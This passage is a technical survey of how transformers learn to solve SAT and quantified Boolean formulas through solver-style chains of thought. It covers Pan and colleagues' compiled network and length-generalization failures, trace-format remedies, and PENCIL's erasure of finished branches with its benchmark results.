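In the second row, C1 and C2 both score 1. To find the forced literals, the network adds the vectors of these two clauses, which gives (0,0,1,2,2,1), and caps every entry at 1. It then sets the entries for x1 and x2 to 0, because those variables already have values. This leaves (0,0,1,0,0,1), so x3 and ¬x3 are both forced.

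That is already a contradiction, but the conflict test checks each clause separately, and no clause is false yet. The network writes one of the two literals, say 3. C2 then scores 0, and the network backtracks. If it had written -3, C1 would have scored 0 instead.

A transformer can carry out these tests with attention. An attention head compares a vector at the current position with a vector at each earlier position by a dot product. It then returns an average of what those positions hold, weighted heavily towards the highest scores. In the conflict test each clause enters with minus its count of not-yet-false literals, and the first token of the text enters with a fixed score of −0.5. If every clause has at least one such literal, no clause scores above −1 and the head attends to the first token. If some clause has none, it scores 0 and wins. Where the head attends therefore tells the network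 whether there is a conflict. For unit propagation the fixed score is −1.5, so the clauses with exactly one literal left win, and the head returns the average of their vectors. (This fails if some clause is already false, but in that case the network backtracks anyway.)

### The theorem and the compiled network

Pan and colleagues prove that for any p and c, some transformer decides every 3-SAT formula with at most p variables and at most c clauses by writing a chain of thought. It has 7 layers, 5 attention heads per layer and O(p²) parameters, and it writes at most p·2^(p+1) tokens. The first four layers mostly find the last separator or BT and the last D, add up the literals of each clause and of the current attempt, and work out which token to copy next. The fifth layer runs the tests on the clauses, and the last two combine the results to choose a token.

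The theorem provides a different network for each size, so it does not show that any single transformer solves SAT in general. Complexity theorists call this a non-uniform result. The bound on the length is roughly the number of tokens needed to try every assignment, since there are 2^p assignments and writing one out with a D before every literal takes 2p tokens. The bound doesn't depend on the number of clauses, because the network checks them all in parallel.

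For 20 variables, the bound is about 42 million tokens. On the formulas Pan and colleagues tried, the longest traces stayed below 8p·2^(0.08p), or about 485 tokens for 20 variables. Unit propagation cuts off most of the search at this size. The exponent still grows with p, as expected for a DPLL solver on random formulas near the hardest ratio.

A proof of this kind can hide mistakes, so Pan and colleagues also built the network. They wrote a compiler called PARAT, which takes a program in the style of NumPy (the usual Python library for numerical arrays) and produces transformer weights that compute the same thing. The program cannot contain loops or branches that depend on the data, since one pass through a transformer has neither. They compiled a network for formulas with up to 20 variables and 88 clauses, and it gave the right verdict on every formula in 51 datasets of 2,000 formulas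 each, three datasets for each number of variables from 4 to 20.

The only delicate part of the compiled network is its attention. The proof assumes heads that attend only to the highest-scoring positions, but softmax, the function transformers use, gives every position some weight. The compiler therefore multiplies all scores by a constant β to concentrate the weight on the top positions. The network made no mistakes on any of the paired datasets when β was 17.5 or higher. At lower values it made mistakes, and more of them on formulas with more variables.

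The compiled network is a fairly small transformer that solves formulas with 12 variables without error, so when a trained transformer fails on one, we can't blame the task or the use of next-token prediction. The comparison is not exact, though, because the compiled network receives each token's position as a plain number, which makes it easy to compute things like "the same place in the previous attempt". The trained networks use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which builds the distance between two tokens into their attention score and doesn't directly provide a position number.

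### Training on formulas and traces

The training study used the LLaMA architecture with 70 million and 160 million parameters (the appendix lists the larger one as 140 million). There were six training sets of 500,000 formulas each, half satisfiable and half not. Three had 6 to 10 variables and three had 11 to 15. The ratio of clauses to variables was always between 4.1 and 4.4, so counting clauses gives almost nothing away. Within each size range, the three sets came from different distributions:

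- The marginal set consists of pairs, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, that differ in a single literal, much like NeuroSAT's training pairs.
- The random set has independently drawn clauses.
- The skewed set favours some variables over others, and for each variable it favours one sign.

Pan and colleagues generated the traces with a custom solver. They also shuffled the variable numbers in training, so that training data with only ten-variable formulas still included all the literal tokens from 1 to 20 and from -1 to -20.

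They tested every network on all three distributions and scored both answer accuracy and full trace correctness. Answer accuracy ranged from 99.11% to 100%. Full trace correctness varied much more:

| Tested on | Trained on marginal | Trained on random | Trained on skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, 6–10 variables | 98.50% | 97.33% | 88.72% |
| Random, 6–10 | 99.40% | 99.04% | 93.12% |
| Skewed, 6–10 | 99.38% | 99.16% | 97.72% |
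| Marginal, 11–15 | 98.66% | 97.57% | 86.06% |
| Random, 11–15 | 98.56% | 97.99% | 91.70% |
| Skewed, 11–15 | 97.02% | 95.98% | 91.51% |

Training on marginal formulas gave the best traces in every row, even those with skewed test formulas, where one would expect training on skewed formulas to work better. Perhaps skewed formulas need fewer backtracks, so a network trained on them gets less practice at the hardest moves, but Pan and colleagues did not test this.

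The results on the marginal test set are good evidence that the networks weren't guessing from surface statistics. Such statistics are nearly useless on paired formulas, yet the networks scored above 99.8%, even after training on a different distribution. Pan and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, in which transformers that answered logic puzzles in a single pass, without a chain of thought, failed on puzzles from a new distribution. The two studies used different problems, so the comparison is indirect.

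### Why many traces are correct

To measure full trace correctness, Pan and colleagues check the network's text against abstract DPLL, a formal description of DPLL as a set of permitted moves, published by Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli in 2005. A state consists of the formula and an ordered list of literals, some marked as decisions. From such a state the solver may

- add a literal that some clause forces;
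- add any unassigned literal as a decision;
- if some clause is false, remove the last decision and everything after it, and add the opposite literal without a decision mark;
- answer UNSAT if some clause is false and the list contains no decision;
- answer SAT if every clause is true.

The checker reads the trace from left to right and tests whether each move is allowed. The rules leave the choice of variable and value open. On F, `D -1 SAT` is as correct as the longer trace above, because setting x1 to false makes all three clauses true. The compiled network would probably output this shorter trace, since its program picks the literal that occurs most often in the remaining clauses. `D 1 D 2 -3 BT D 1 -2 3 SAT` is also correct.

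Training still uses only one trace per formula, so the network loses a little whenever it gives probability to a legal move that the solver didn't choose. Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, changed the loss for this reason. At each step their loss is

$$-\sum_{i\in S}\log p_i,$$

where S is the set of all valid next moves. It is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over S. They trained a 42-million-parameter transformer on transcripts of depth-first search with guesses and backtracking. It solved 99% of random Sudoku puzzles, and 99% of formulas in 1-in-3 SAT, a variant in which exactly one literal per clause must be true. In both tasks the network only has to find a solution, so the figures don't show whether it could refute a formula that has none.

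### Right answers with wrong steps

In the worst cell of the table, the network trained on skewed formulas got 99.81% of the verdicts right on marginal formulas with 11 to 15 variables, but only 86.06% of the traces. About one in seven of its correct verdicts had a trace with at least one illegal step.

The trace `D 1 3 -2 SAT` for F contains a faulty step but still reaches the right verdict. After x1 is set true, no clause forces x3, so writing 3 without a D is illegal. C2 then does force x2 false, and the resulting assignment satisfies every clause.

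The network can also make an illegal step on an unsatisfiable formula and still answer correctly. If it wrongly treats a guess as forced, it will never try the opposite value, which leaves part of the search undone. It will still end in UNSAT and get credit, because the formula has no solution. An illegal step makes the final answer wrong only in special cases, for example when it cuts off the only branch that contains a solution, or when the network misreads a clause at the very end.

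The published scores pool satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. A separate figure for the unsatisfiable half would better show whether the networks can refute formulas. NeuroSAT was weak at this and produced no complete refutations. But in most cells at least 95% of all traces were flawless. Because half of the formulas were unsatisfiable, at least 90% of the traces for unsatisfiable formulas in those cells must have been complete refutations.

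### Failure on more variables

Pan and colleagues then tested the same networks on formulas with 4 to 20 variables. Accuracy on both verdicts and traces fell drastically once formulas had more variables than those in the training range. A network that runs out of context before it produces a verdict counts as wrong, so verdict accuracy can drop far below the 50% that guessing would give.

Their explanation is that the transformer in the theorem's proof grows with the number of variables p, so a network of fixed size should not be able to learn a procedure for formulas of every size. This may well be true for very large p, but it explains these results poorly. The theorem establishes that a network with O(p²) parameters is enough, not that a smaller one must fail. The compiled network also handles every size from 4 to 20 variables with one fixed set of weights. Its clause vectors need 40 entries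 at 20 variables, while the trained networks use vectors of 512 or 768. The trained networks therefore had plenty of room for a procedure that covers 20 variables, but they didn't learn one from training on smaller formulas.

Pan and colleagues also put forward a better version of the argument, based on the sharpness of attention. A network trained on formulas with up to 10 variables needs heads just sharp enough to pick one clause out of 44. With 20 variables, there are up to 88 clauses and the text is longer, so more of the attention weight goes to the wrong positions. The experiments with β show that the compiled network does fail in this way. But the required sharpness grows only with the logarithm of the text length. When the number of competing positions doubles, a head can compensate by raising the gap between the best score and the rest by ln 2, about 0.7. This alone should cause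 a gradual decline in accuracy, unless training leaves the heads with almost no margin.

The length of the traces doesn't explain much by itself either. If a network writes 98.5% of its ten-variable traces without error and a typical trace has 100 tokens, it makes about one error in 6,600 tokens. At that rate, a trace of 485 tokens would still be flawless about 93% of the time, so the error rate per token must go up on larger formulas. The context limit of 850 tokens is not an obvious cause, because a formula with 20 variables takes up to 352 tokens, which leaves just enough room for 485 more. A network that chooses its guesses badly or starts to loop would run out of room, but as a result of those earlier problems.

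Unfamiliar token positions are a more plausible explanation. If the training solver was about as efficient as the compiled network, the longest training sequences, for formulas with 6 to 10 variables, had about 315 tokens. A formula with 20 variables is longer than that before the trace begins, so the network has to relate tokens at distances that never occurred in training. The explanation is weaker for formulas with 11 variables, most of which fit within the training lengths.

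Some rules also fit the training data perfectly but fail immediately outside it. When the training formulas have 6 to 10 variables, no attempt contains more than ten literals. A network could learn to expect a verdict or a BT after at most ten literals, and the loss would not penalize this.

The experiment can't separate these causes because variables, clauses, text length and trace length all increase together. One could separate them by testing 12-variable formulas with few enough clauses to keep the whole sequence within the lengths seen in training. If the networks failed on those too, unfamiliar positions would not be the reason.

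### Copying and looking things up

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the format of the trace. They study which written procedures a transformer can learn from short examples and then continue correctly on longer ones, using an idealized model of learning in which the network picks the simplest solution that fits the training data. They prove that, with a fixed set of tokens and standard position encodings, only problems in the class TC⁰ have a chain of thought that is guaranteed to generalize from short examples to longer ones. TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits with counting gates can solve, and under standard conjectures 3-SAT lies far outside it.

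The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Pan and colleagues' networks, because it assumes a fixed set of tokens and formulas with more variables need more distinct tokens. The proof also concerns the limit of very long inputs, so it establishes nothing definite about the step from 10 variables to 12. But it rests on two obstacles that are very relevant here: copying long strings in which the same tokens recur, and finding the most recent occurrence of something. Pan and colleagues' format requires both at every backtrack. The network has to find the last BT and the last D, then copy a stretch of the previous attempt, whose literals also appear in many older attempts.

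Kraus and colleagues propose giving each memory cell a unique name, which they call a signpost, and logging only changes of value, with the old value and the new one. A SAT trace already has signposts to some extent, since every variable has its own token. For F, the log for x2 would read "unassigned to true" and later "true to false". To find the current value, the network only has to count the changes to and from each value. There has been one change to "true" and one away from it, which cancel, and one change to "false" that has not been undone, so x2 is false. A transformer can do this counting over any distance, without searching for the latest entry.

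They prove that with both changes, again under the idealized model, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine and generalize to longer runs. That would include a machine that runs DPLL. In their experiments, networks trained from scratch failed to generalize to longer inputs on three tasks (parity, Boolean formulas without variables, and sequences of permutations), and the new formats improved generalization.

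Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, changed the position encoding instead. Their task is also to evaluate Boolean formulas without variables, such as ((1∨0)∧(∼0)), where ∼ means negation. Their encoding counts opening and closing brackets to give each token its nesting depth. The network evaluates the innermost brackets in each pass until one value remains. After training on formulas of depth 1 and 2, the 280-parameter network was exactly right at any depth. This shows how much the position encoding can matter, but this encoding practically contains the algorithm, and evaluating a formula, unlike DPLL, requires no guesses. A similar encoding for DPLL might count positions from the last BT, but nobody seems to have tried it on these traces.

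### Solver traces on larger formulas

The closest follow-up to the failed test, the 2026 conference contribution *Large Language Models in SAT Reasoning*, uses a stronger solver and moves the bookkeeping out of the network. Hyner, Dušek and colleagues trained small transformers of 9.5 million parameters on traces of a simple CDCL solver. They split each run into separate traces for the main loop, unit propagation and conflict analysis, the step in which the solver learns a new clause. The assignment and the clauses are stored in external memory. When the network writes a command to read them, a program inserts their current contents into the text, so the network never has to find a variable's latest value among older ones.

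It trained on formulas with 5 to 15 variables. The table shows how often a trace matched the solver's exactly, for the network that learned all three procedures together:

| Procedure | 5–15 variables | 16–25 variables | Average calls per larger formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main loop | 99.6% | 87.7% | 18.3 |
| Unit propagation | 96.9% | 65.0% | 24.9 |
| Conflict analysis | 94.3% | 47.1% | 9.2 |

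Accuracy declines but does not collapse, which fits the idea that finding and copying the search state is a large part of the difficulty. But each percentage is for a single call. If errors were independent, the model would get all 25 or so calls of unit propagation on a larger formula exactly right about once in 45,000 formulas. The true rate is probably higher because errors cluster in hard formulas, but a complete run without errors must still be rare. Exact match is also stricter than Pan and colleagues' checker, though less so than usual because this solver assigns variables in a fixed order. Some of the decline may also come from lack of room, because the longer traces average 3,858 tokens and the context holds 4,096.

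Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, report much better results with a format they call TAIL, in which a program writes out every elementary step of an algorithm. Before each step, the text repeats all the values the step needs. In a DPLL trace, that would mean writing out C1 and the current values of x1 and x2 just before concluding x3. This makes the trace longer, but the network can work from text a few tokens back. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained language model with about 7 billion parameters, on 18 tasks from eight families of algorithms, including backtracking.

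After training only on short examples of the backtracking task chosen for closer study, the model solved 83.6% of medium-length problems and 76% of long ones, up from 7.2% and 4.0%. Without the repeated values it solved 80.0% and 69.2%, so repetition helped only moderately here. Splitting the work into small steps mattered more; with larger steps, the model solved 61.4% of the long problems. In further tests on several tasks, replacing a fifth of the short training examples with medium and long ones brought accuracy on long inputs close to its maximum on most tasks.

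These accuracies measure only the final answers, and Pan and colleagues' results show that a model can answer accurately even when many of its traces are faulty. The model was also about a hundred times larger than Pan and colleagues' smaller one and had been pretrained on a vast amount of text. Still, the result makes it likely that transformers can, in principle, carry out a backtracking procedure at lengths beyond those they trained on.

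*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) separates two challenges that Pan and colleagues' test combines. The first is handling longer inputs, which remains difficult even with carefully tuned position encodings. The second is reasoning for longer in total while each piece of text the model reads stays about as long as in training. The paper describes the second as significantly simpler, and the total length of the reasoning in its Sudoku experiments varied by orders of magnitude. Pan and colleagues' traces would suit this approach, since everything before the latest attempt could be deleted. The formula would remain, however, and at about 17 tokens per variable, it doubles in length between 10 variables and 20.

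## Erasing finished branches: PENCIL on SAT and QBF

An ordinary trace keeps every failed branch in the context. After the DPLL run on F backtracks from x2 true to x2 false, the network rereads the failed attempt before generating each later token. That attempt takes up only a few tokens, but on ten-variable QBFs the record of the search can reach 151,661 tokens. The formula and the current branch would fit into 649. PENCIL, the system of Yang and colleagues, deletes each branch as soon as its result is known.

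### The erasing rule

PENCIL combines an ordinary transformer, which writes one token at a time, with a small fixed program that shortens the text. The network's vocabulary includes three extra tokens, and the program applies one rule to them:

`C [CALL] T [SEP] A [RETURN]  ⇒  C A`

C is the context so far, T is the intermediate thoughts, and A is the answer they led to. When the network writes `[RETURN]`, the program deletes T and the three special tokens and attaches A to the end of C. The network then continues from the shortened text. Programming languages handle function calls in much the same way, freeing the memory for a function's local variables once it returns and keeping only the result.

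Calls can be nested, so C may contain other `[CALL]` tokens whose work is unfinished. The program matches the last `[RETURN]` with the nearest `[SEP]` before it and the nearest `[CALL]` before that, so there is never more than one match.

The program deletes reliably, but the network determines when to return and what to put into A. If the network returns a wrong verdict, the steps that would have exposed the mistake are gone, so it cannot go back over the faulty conclusion. Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026) name this as a weakness of the method in *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*.

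### Ten erasures on a small sentence

The table applies the rule to ∃x1∀x2∃x3 F, trying "true" first as before. It omits the formula, which stays at the start of the context throughout. The context just before an erasure is the right-hand cell of the previous row followed by the new text.

| | The network adds | Context after the erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[CALL] ∃x1 x1=T [CALL] ∀x2 x2=T [CALL] ∃x3 x3=T [CALL] C1 true C2 false [SEP] false [RETURN]` | `[CALL] ∃x1 x1=T [CALL] ∀x2 x2=T [CALL] ∃x3 x3=T false` |
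| 2 | `x3=F [CALL] C1 false [SEP] false [RETURN]` | `[CALL] ∃x1 x1=T [CALL] ∀x2 x2=T [CALL] ∃x3 x3=T false x3=F false` |
| 3 | `[SEP] false [RETURN]` | `[CALL] ∃x1 x1=T [CALL] ∀x2 x2=T false` |
| 4 | `[SEP] false [RETURN]` | `[CALL] ∃x1 x1=T false` |
| 5 | `x1=F [CALL] ∀x2 x2=T [CALL] ∃x3 x3=T [CALL] C1 true C2 true C3 true [SEP] true [RETURN]` | `[CALL] ∃x1 x1=T false x1=F [CALL] ∀x2 x2=T [CALL] ∃x3 x3=T true` |
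| 6 | `[SEP] true [RETURN]` | `[CALL] ∃x1 x1=T false x1=F [CALL] ∀x2 x2=T true` |
| 7 | `x2=F [CALL] ∃x3 x3=T [CALL] C1 true C2 true C3 true [SEP] true [RETURN]` | `[CALL] ∃x1 x1=T false x1=F [CALL] ∀x2 x2=T true x2=F [CALL] ∃x3 x3=T true` |
| 8 | `[SEP] true [RETURN]` | `[CALL] ∃x1 x1=T false x1=F [CALL] ∀x2 x2=T true x2=F true` |
| 9 | `[SEP] true [RETURN]` | `[CALL] ∃x1 x1=T false x1=F true` |
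| 10 | `[SEP] true [RETURN]` | `true` |

If every item counts as one token, the network writes 73 tokens in this run, but the context never holds more than 23 of them.

The word `false` after `x3=T` is all that remains of the first failed check. The network's next step depends on the quantifier in front. After the first erasure, the quantifier is ∃x3, so the network tries the other value of x3. After the third, it is ∀x2, and one failure makes the whole ∀x2 formula false, so the network passes `false` upward without trying x2 false. It can make both decisions from the last few tokens of the context.

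The real traces are wordier. Before checking clauses, the network copies the whole current assignment, then writes each clause next to its truth value, so a check never depends on distant text. The solver behind these traces tries "false" first and would reach no dead branches on this sentence. A four-variable sentence that Yang and colleagues print in full takes 25 erasures.

### Why SAT needs more room than QBF

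The SAT traces follow DPLL and have a different layout. Each call opens with what remains of the formula. For F, the text up to the first contradiction would be

`[CALL] (¬x1∨¬x2∨x3)∧(¬x1∨¬x2∨¬x3)∧(¬x1∨x2∨x3) try x1=T [CALL] (¬x2∨x3)∧(¬x2∨¬x3)∧(x2∨x3) try x2=T [CALL] (x3)∧(¬x3) found x3 let x3=T [SEP] false [RETURN]`

The erasure removes the innermost call, leaving text that ends in `try x2=T false`. The network continues with `try x2=F`, opens a call on the one remaining clause, (x3), and finds it satisfiable.

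In the format of Pan and colleagues, the network had to work out internally, before every token, what was left of each clause. In PENCIL, it writes down what is left. This makes unit propagation easy, because a forced literal appears alone in its brackets. But it takes space, since every open level of the search holds its own copy of the formula, each a little shorter than the one above it.

The longest sequences at ten variables show the difference:

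| | Without erasing | With erasing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 13,804 tokens | 2,507 tokens | 5.5 |
| QBF | 151,661 tokens | 649 tokens | 234 |

AI Singapore's *Empowering LLMs to Think Deeper by Erasing Thoughts* (2025), a plain-language account of PENCIL by its inventors, gives the context for SAT as O(n), proportional to the depth of the search. This counts levels rather than tokens. Each of up to n levels can hold a copy of up to 4.3n clauses, so the number of tokens can grow roughly like n². That growth is still polynomial, so the main point stands, but it explains why SAT gains so much less than QBF at this size. The longest SAT sequence doesn't fit into the network's 2,048-token context window.

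### Cutting one trace into training pieces

To make training data, a program runs the solver, prints the complete record, including the special tokens, and then replays the erasures. Each `[RETURN]` ends one training piece. The run in the table above gives eleven pieces. The first is the formula followed by the new text of row 1. The second is the formula, the shortened context from row 1 and the new text of row 2. The eleventh is the formula, the verdict `true` and an end-of-text marker.

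Only the new tokens of a piece carry loss. Let Nᵢ be the positions of the new tokens in piece i, and cᵢ the shortened context with which the piece begins. Training then minimizes

$$L=-\sum_i\sum_{t\in N_i}\log p\big(y_t \mid c_i,\ \text{new tokens of piece } i \text{ before } y_t\big).$$

The text `∃x1 x1=T` appears in ten of the eleven pieces but contributes to the loss only in the first, where the network has to write it. Likewise, `false` counts only when the network writes it between `[SEP]` and `[RETURN]`. Every token the solver wrote therefore counts once, as in ordinary training on the full trace. The only difference is the network's input for each prediction.

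By default, Yang and colleagues put all pieces of a formula into the same batch, but drawing pieces at random from all formulas worked about as well. This is consistent with the design, since each piece contains everything the network needs to continue it.

At test time, a transformer stores internal vectors for the tokens it has read so that it doesn't have to compute them again. After an erasure, the vectors for C remain valid. The program discards and recomputes the vectors for A, because the network computed them while T was still present and they could contain information about the deleted thoughts.

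### The benchmark and its results

Yang and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer from scratch, with 10.63 million parameters and a context window of 2,048 tokens. The SAT formulas were 3-SAT with 4.3 clauses per variable. In the QBFs, each variable was existential with probability 0.5. The number of variables, n, ranged from 3 to 10. They trained the network on freshly generated formulas until it stopped improving, and each test used 100 held-out formulas, balanced between true and false verdicts.

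The experiment compared three networks. The first learned to give only the verdict, without a trace. The second learned an ordinary chain of thought, with nothing erased. The third was PENCIL, which erases finished branches. The second and third learned from the same solver records and used the same special tokens, so any difference between them comes from the erasing.

Results on SAT, in percent:

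| n | Answers, no trace | Answers, chain of thought | Answers, PENCIL | Trace rate, chain of thought | Trace rate, PENCIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |
| 4 | 57 | 100 | 100 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 46 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 97.1 |
| 6 | 51 | 99 | 99 | 96.2 | 95.9 |
| 7 | 46 | 84 | 99 | 74.0 | 91.8 |
| 8 | 51 | 63 | 100 | 69.9 | 93.3 |
| 9 | 49 | 54 | 100 | 63.8 | 92.9 |
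| 10 | 51 | 50 | 100 | 51.4 | 83.0 |

Results on QBF, in percent:

| n | Answers, no trace | Answers, chain of thought | Answers, PENCIL | Trace rate, chain of thought | Trace rate, PENCIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 85 | 97 | 100 | 98.3 | 100 |
| 6 | 68 | 94 | 100 | 93.9 | 100 |
| 7 | 60 | 74 | 100 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 8 | 69 | 72 | 100 | 49.4 | 100 |
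| 9 | 71 | 69 | 100 | 40.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 66 | 73 | 100 | 32.8 | 100 |

The text of the PENCIL paper gives 61% for chain of thought on QBF at n=10, but its table gives 73%. The table is probably right, since Yang and colleagues showed 73% again in a talk in May 2025. The discrepancy matters little, because the sampling error of a score on 100 test formulas is about five points, and both figures are close to the 66% that the network without a trace achieves.

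PENCIL's result on QBF is remarkable because even a network with 99.99% accuracy per token would almost never write the longest traces without an error. If the average run at n=10 were only a tenth as long as the longest, 100 test formulas would still require about 1.5 million tokens, and the network wrote them with almost no deviation from the solver. Erasing seems to help by making each token easier to predict, not by reducing the number of tokens the network has to write. The network predicts each token from at most 649 tokens of text, whose patterns it has seen many times.

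The network copies the QBF solver perfectly and the SAT solver less well, even though QBF is the harder problem. Each move in the QBF traces is very simple. The network flips a value, copies an assignment or checks one clause, and the solver doesn't use unit propagation. In the SAT traces, the network has to rewrite up to 43 clauses after each guess, dropping the clauses that have become true and the literals that have become false. So how well a network imitates a solver depends more on how simple each step is than on the complexity class of the problem.

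The test formulas came from the same source as the training formulas and had the same sizes, so the results do not measure length generalization, at which Pan and colleagues' networks failed.

### Guessing on small QBFs

Without a trace, the network does no better than chance on SAT from n=5 onwards. On QBF, its accuracy is 90% at n=3 and still clearly above 50% at n=10. Since the verdicts are balanced, some feature of the QBFs must help predict the answer.

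Their small size alone can't be the reason. With three variables, a three-literal clause rules out one of the eight assignments. A SAT formula at n=3 is therefore unsatisfiable exactly when its 13 or so clauses include all eight sign patterns, which a network could check without search. Yet the network without a trace reached only 66% on these formulas.

The QBFs look easier. In the printed four-variable example, each clause has two or three literals, and five of the eight clauses contain both a variable and its negation. Those five are always true, so only the other three matter. With more variables, random clauses should contain such pairs less often.

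A quantified sentence can also be false because of a single clause. If every variable in a clause is universal, and none appears with both signs, the opponent can make the clause false and win. This happens with probability 1/4 for a clause with two different variables and 1/8 for a clause with three. A true sentence never contains such a clause, so a network that answers "false" when a sentence contains one and "true" otherwise is right on all true sentences. It would reach 90% overall if 80% of the false sentences contained such a clause. This is only a candidate explanation, but the rule requires no search or trace, and a network could learn it easily.

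Correct answers on QBFs with up to five variables are therefore weak evidence that a network has searched. The argument that PENCIL searches depends on its perfect traces and its results on larger QBFs.

### Right answers and an 83% trace rate

On SAT at n=10, PENCIL answers all 100 formulas correctly, but its trace rate is only 83%. What that means depends on how the rate is computed. Sung and colleagues, who use the same measure, give the formula. For a reference trace x and a written trace x̂,

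$$\text{trace rate}=\frac{\text{number of positions } i \text{ with } x_i=\hat x_i}{\max(|x|,|\hat x|)}.$$

The comparison goes position by position, so one missing token shifts everything after it. Take the short DPLL trace for F from the first section:

`x1=T x2=T C1:x3=T C2:x3=F conflict x2=F C3:x3=T SAT`

If a network leaves out `C1:x3=T` and writes the rest correctly, only the first two of eight items still match, so the trace rate is 25%.

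An average of 83% could therefore reflect very different behaviour. If traces that deviate keep half of their score on average, about a third of the traces deviate and the rest are exact. Alternatively, nearly every trace could deviate near its end.

The deviations could be harmless, such as propagating two forced literals in the other order, which DPLL allows, or miscopying a clause that plays no further role. The deviations could also be illegal steps that happened not to change the verdict. In the printed examples, the solver always branches on the lowest-numbered open variable and propagates the first clause with one literal left, so a perfect imitator would not deviate. Some of the loss may come from the few contexts that exceed the window. Trace rate can't distinguish legal deviations from illegal ones, but full trace correctness, the measure Pan and colleagues used, would.

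Yang and colleagues conclude from the trace rates that PENCIL precisely follows the steps of the intended algorithm. That is a fair description of the text it writes for QBF, but it is too strong for SAT at n=10.

Trace rate and accuracy can even move in opposite directions. Sung and colleagues trained networks on the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. When they gave a PENCIL network an external table for intermediate results, its answer accuracy on ten-item problems rose from 64% to 92%, but its trace rate fell from 40% to 34%.

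### Memory or learning

Chain of thought collapses between n=6 and n=10, but this doesn't show that the network can't learn long traces, because Yang and colleagues cut every sequence longer than the window down to 2,048 tokens. At n=10, that is 15% of the longest SAT record and 1.4% of the longest QBF record, so the cut removes most of the search and possibly the formula too.

The point where the decline begins fits this explanation. Adding one variable can double the number of assignments a QBF run checks, and it also makes each check longer. If the longest record grows like n·2ⁿ, the figure for n=10 implies roughly 950 tokens at n=4 and 2,400 at n=5. On QBF, chain of thought is perfect at n=4 and makes its first mistakes at n=5. On SAT, its trace rates are as good as PENCIL's up to n=6 and fall behind only at n=7.

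Yang and colleagues also compared PENCIL with chain of thought on QBF with 3 to 6 variables, using a context window as long as necessary. Chain of thought then also approached perfect accuracy, so it reached only 94% at n=6 in the main experiment mostly because the window was too short. PENCIL still learned faster, both per training step and per unit of computation, and its lead grew with n. Shorter contexts therefore seem to help learning even when memory is not a constraint.

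Part of PENCIL's lead per unit of computation comes from making fewer comparisons between tokens. The model compares each new token with all tokens before it, so extending a text from a to b tokens takes about (a+b+1)(b−a)/2 comparisons. Writing 151,661 tokens without erasing takes about 11.5 billion comparisons. With a context of at most 649 tokens, the same run takes fewer than 0.1 billion, plus a small number for recomputing the answers. For the longest SAT run, the saving is only about threefold.

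The comparison stops at n=6 because larger problems ran out of memory without erasing, so the steepest part of the fall, from n=7 to n=10, has no direct control. The best substitute comes from a different group, Sung and colleagues, who varied the window on the knapsack problem with networks of 3.17 million parameters and identical training data. With four items, chain of thought solved 78% of the problems in a window of 512 tokens and 21% in a window of 256, while PENCIL solved 98% in both. With eight items, chain of thought solved 6% in the larger window and 0.1% in the smaller, while PENCIL solved 93% in both. Chain of thought therefore collapsed on this problem too, and halving the window was enough to cause most of the collapse.

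The third task of Yang and colleagues, Einstein's puzzle, is written in ordinary English and shows the same pattern. Five houses each have a colour, a nationality, a drink, a cigarette brand and a pet, and the network has to work out from clues who owns the fish. A network with 25.19 million parameters answered 97% of these puzzles correctly with PENCIL and 25% with chain of thought, where guessing among five people gives 20%. PENCIL's trace rate was 78%, so here too the answers were better than the traces. PENCIL also cut the longest context from 151,192 tokens to 3,335. Part of that saving comes from a special use of the rule, in which the answer A itself begins with `[CALL]`. This lets the network replace a long deduction with an updated list of possibilities and continue from there. Without this, the longest context would have been 7,705 tokens.

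### A theorem about memory

Yang and colleagues also prove that PENCIL can, in principle, simulate any Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, by fixed rules. For each machine, there is a transformer of fixed size that lets PENCIL give the same output. When the machine takes t steps and uses s cells of tape, PENCIL writes O(t) tokens and its context never exceeds O(s). Earlier proofs had shown that ordinary chain of thought can also simulate any Turing machine, but with a context that grows in proportion to t.

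The proof first encodes each step of the machine as one token, which records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The network can recover the machine's full configuration from these tokens. Adding up the movements gives the current position, and the latest symbol written there is what the machine reads next. Chain of thought simulates the machine in this way, so the text has t tokens after t steps.

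Most of those tokens are out of date, because the machine has since overwritten the cells. A much shorter list can describe the same tape and position. Yang and colleagues define such a summary by exact conditions. If σ(x) is the summary of a text x and π the function that picks the next token, then

$$\pi(\sigma(x))=\pi(x),\qquad \sigma(x)=\sigma(x')\ \Rightarrow\ \sigma(xy)=\sigma(x'y),\qquad \sigma(\sigma(x))=\sigma(x).$$

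The first condition ensures that the summary contains enough information to determine the next token. The second ensures that two texts with the same summary remain equivalent whatever text is added to both, and the third ensures that summarizing a summary doesn't shorten it further. For a solver, the summary is the search state.

The proof has the network summarize only when the text is more than twice as long as its summary would be. Without summaries, the context would grow to O(t). Summarizing after every step would keep the context at O(s) but raise the total number of tokens written to O(t·s).

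The total number of tokens the network writes, including summaries, stays proportional to t. Suppose the last summary had p tokens, k steps followed, and the new summary has q tokens. The condition gives p + k > 2q. One step can shorten the summary by at most one token, so p ≤ q + k. Together these give k > q/2, so the network writes q tokens of summary only after more than q/2 steps of real work.

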